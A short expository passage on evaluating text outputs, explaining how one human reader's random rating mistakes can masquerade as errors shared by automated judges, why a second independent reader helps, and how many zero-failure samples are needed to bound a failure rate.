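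Human ratings contain errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that if researchers treat one reader's ratings as the truth, that reader's random mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. For example, if a tired reader rates a good text too low, every judge seems to have overrated it. Having a second reader rate the same texts independently can help distinguish the readers' mistakes from the judges' shared errors, because the two readers' random mistakes will usually differ. This doesn't help if both readers have the same bias, such as a dislike of technical writing.

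If readers find no unnatural text among 100 random outputs, the true share of unnatural outputs could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 random outputs without a failure.
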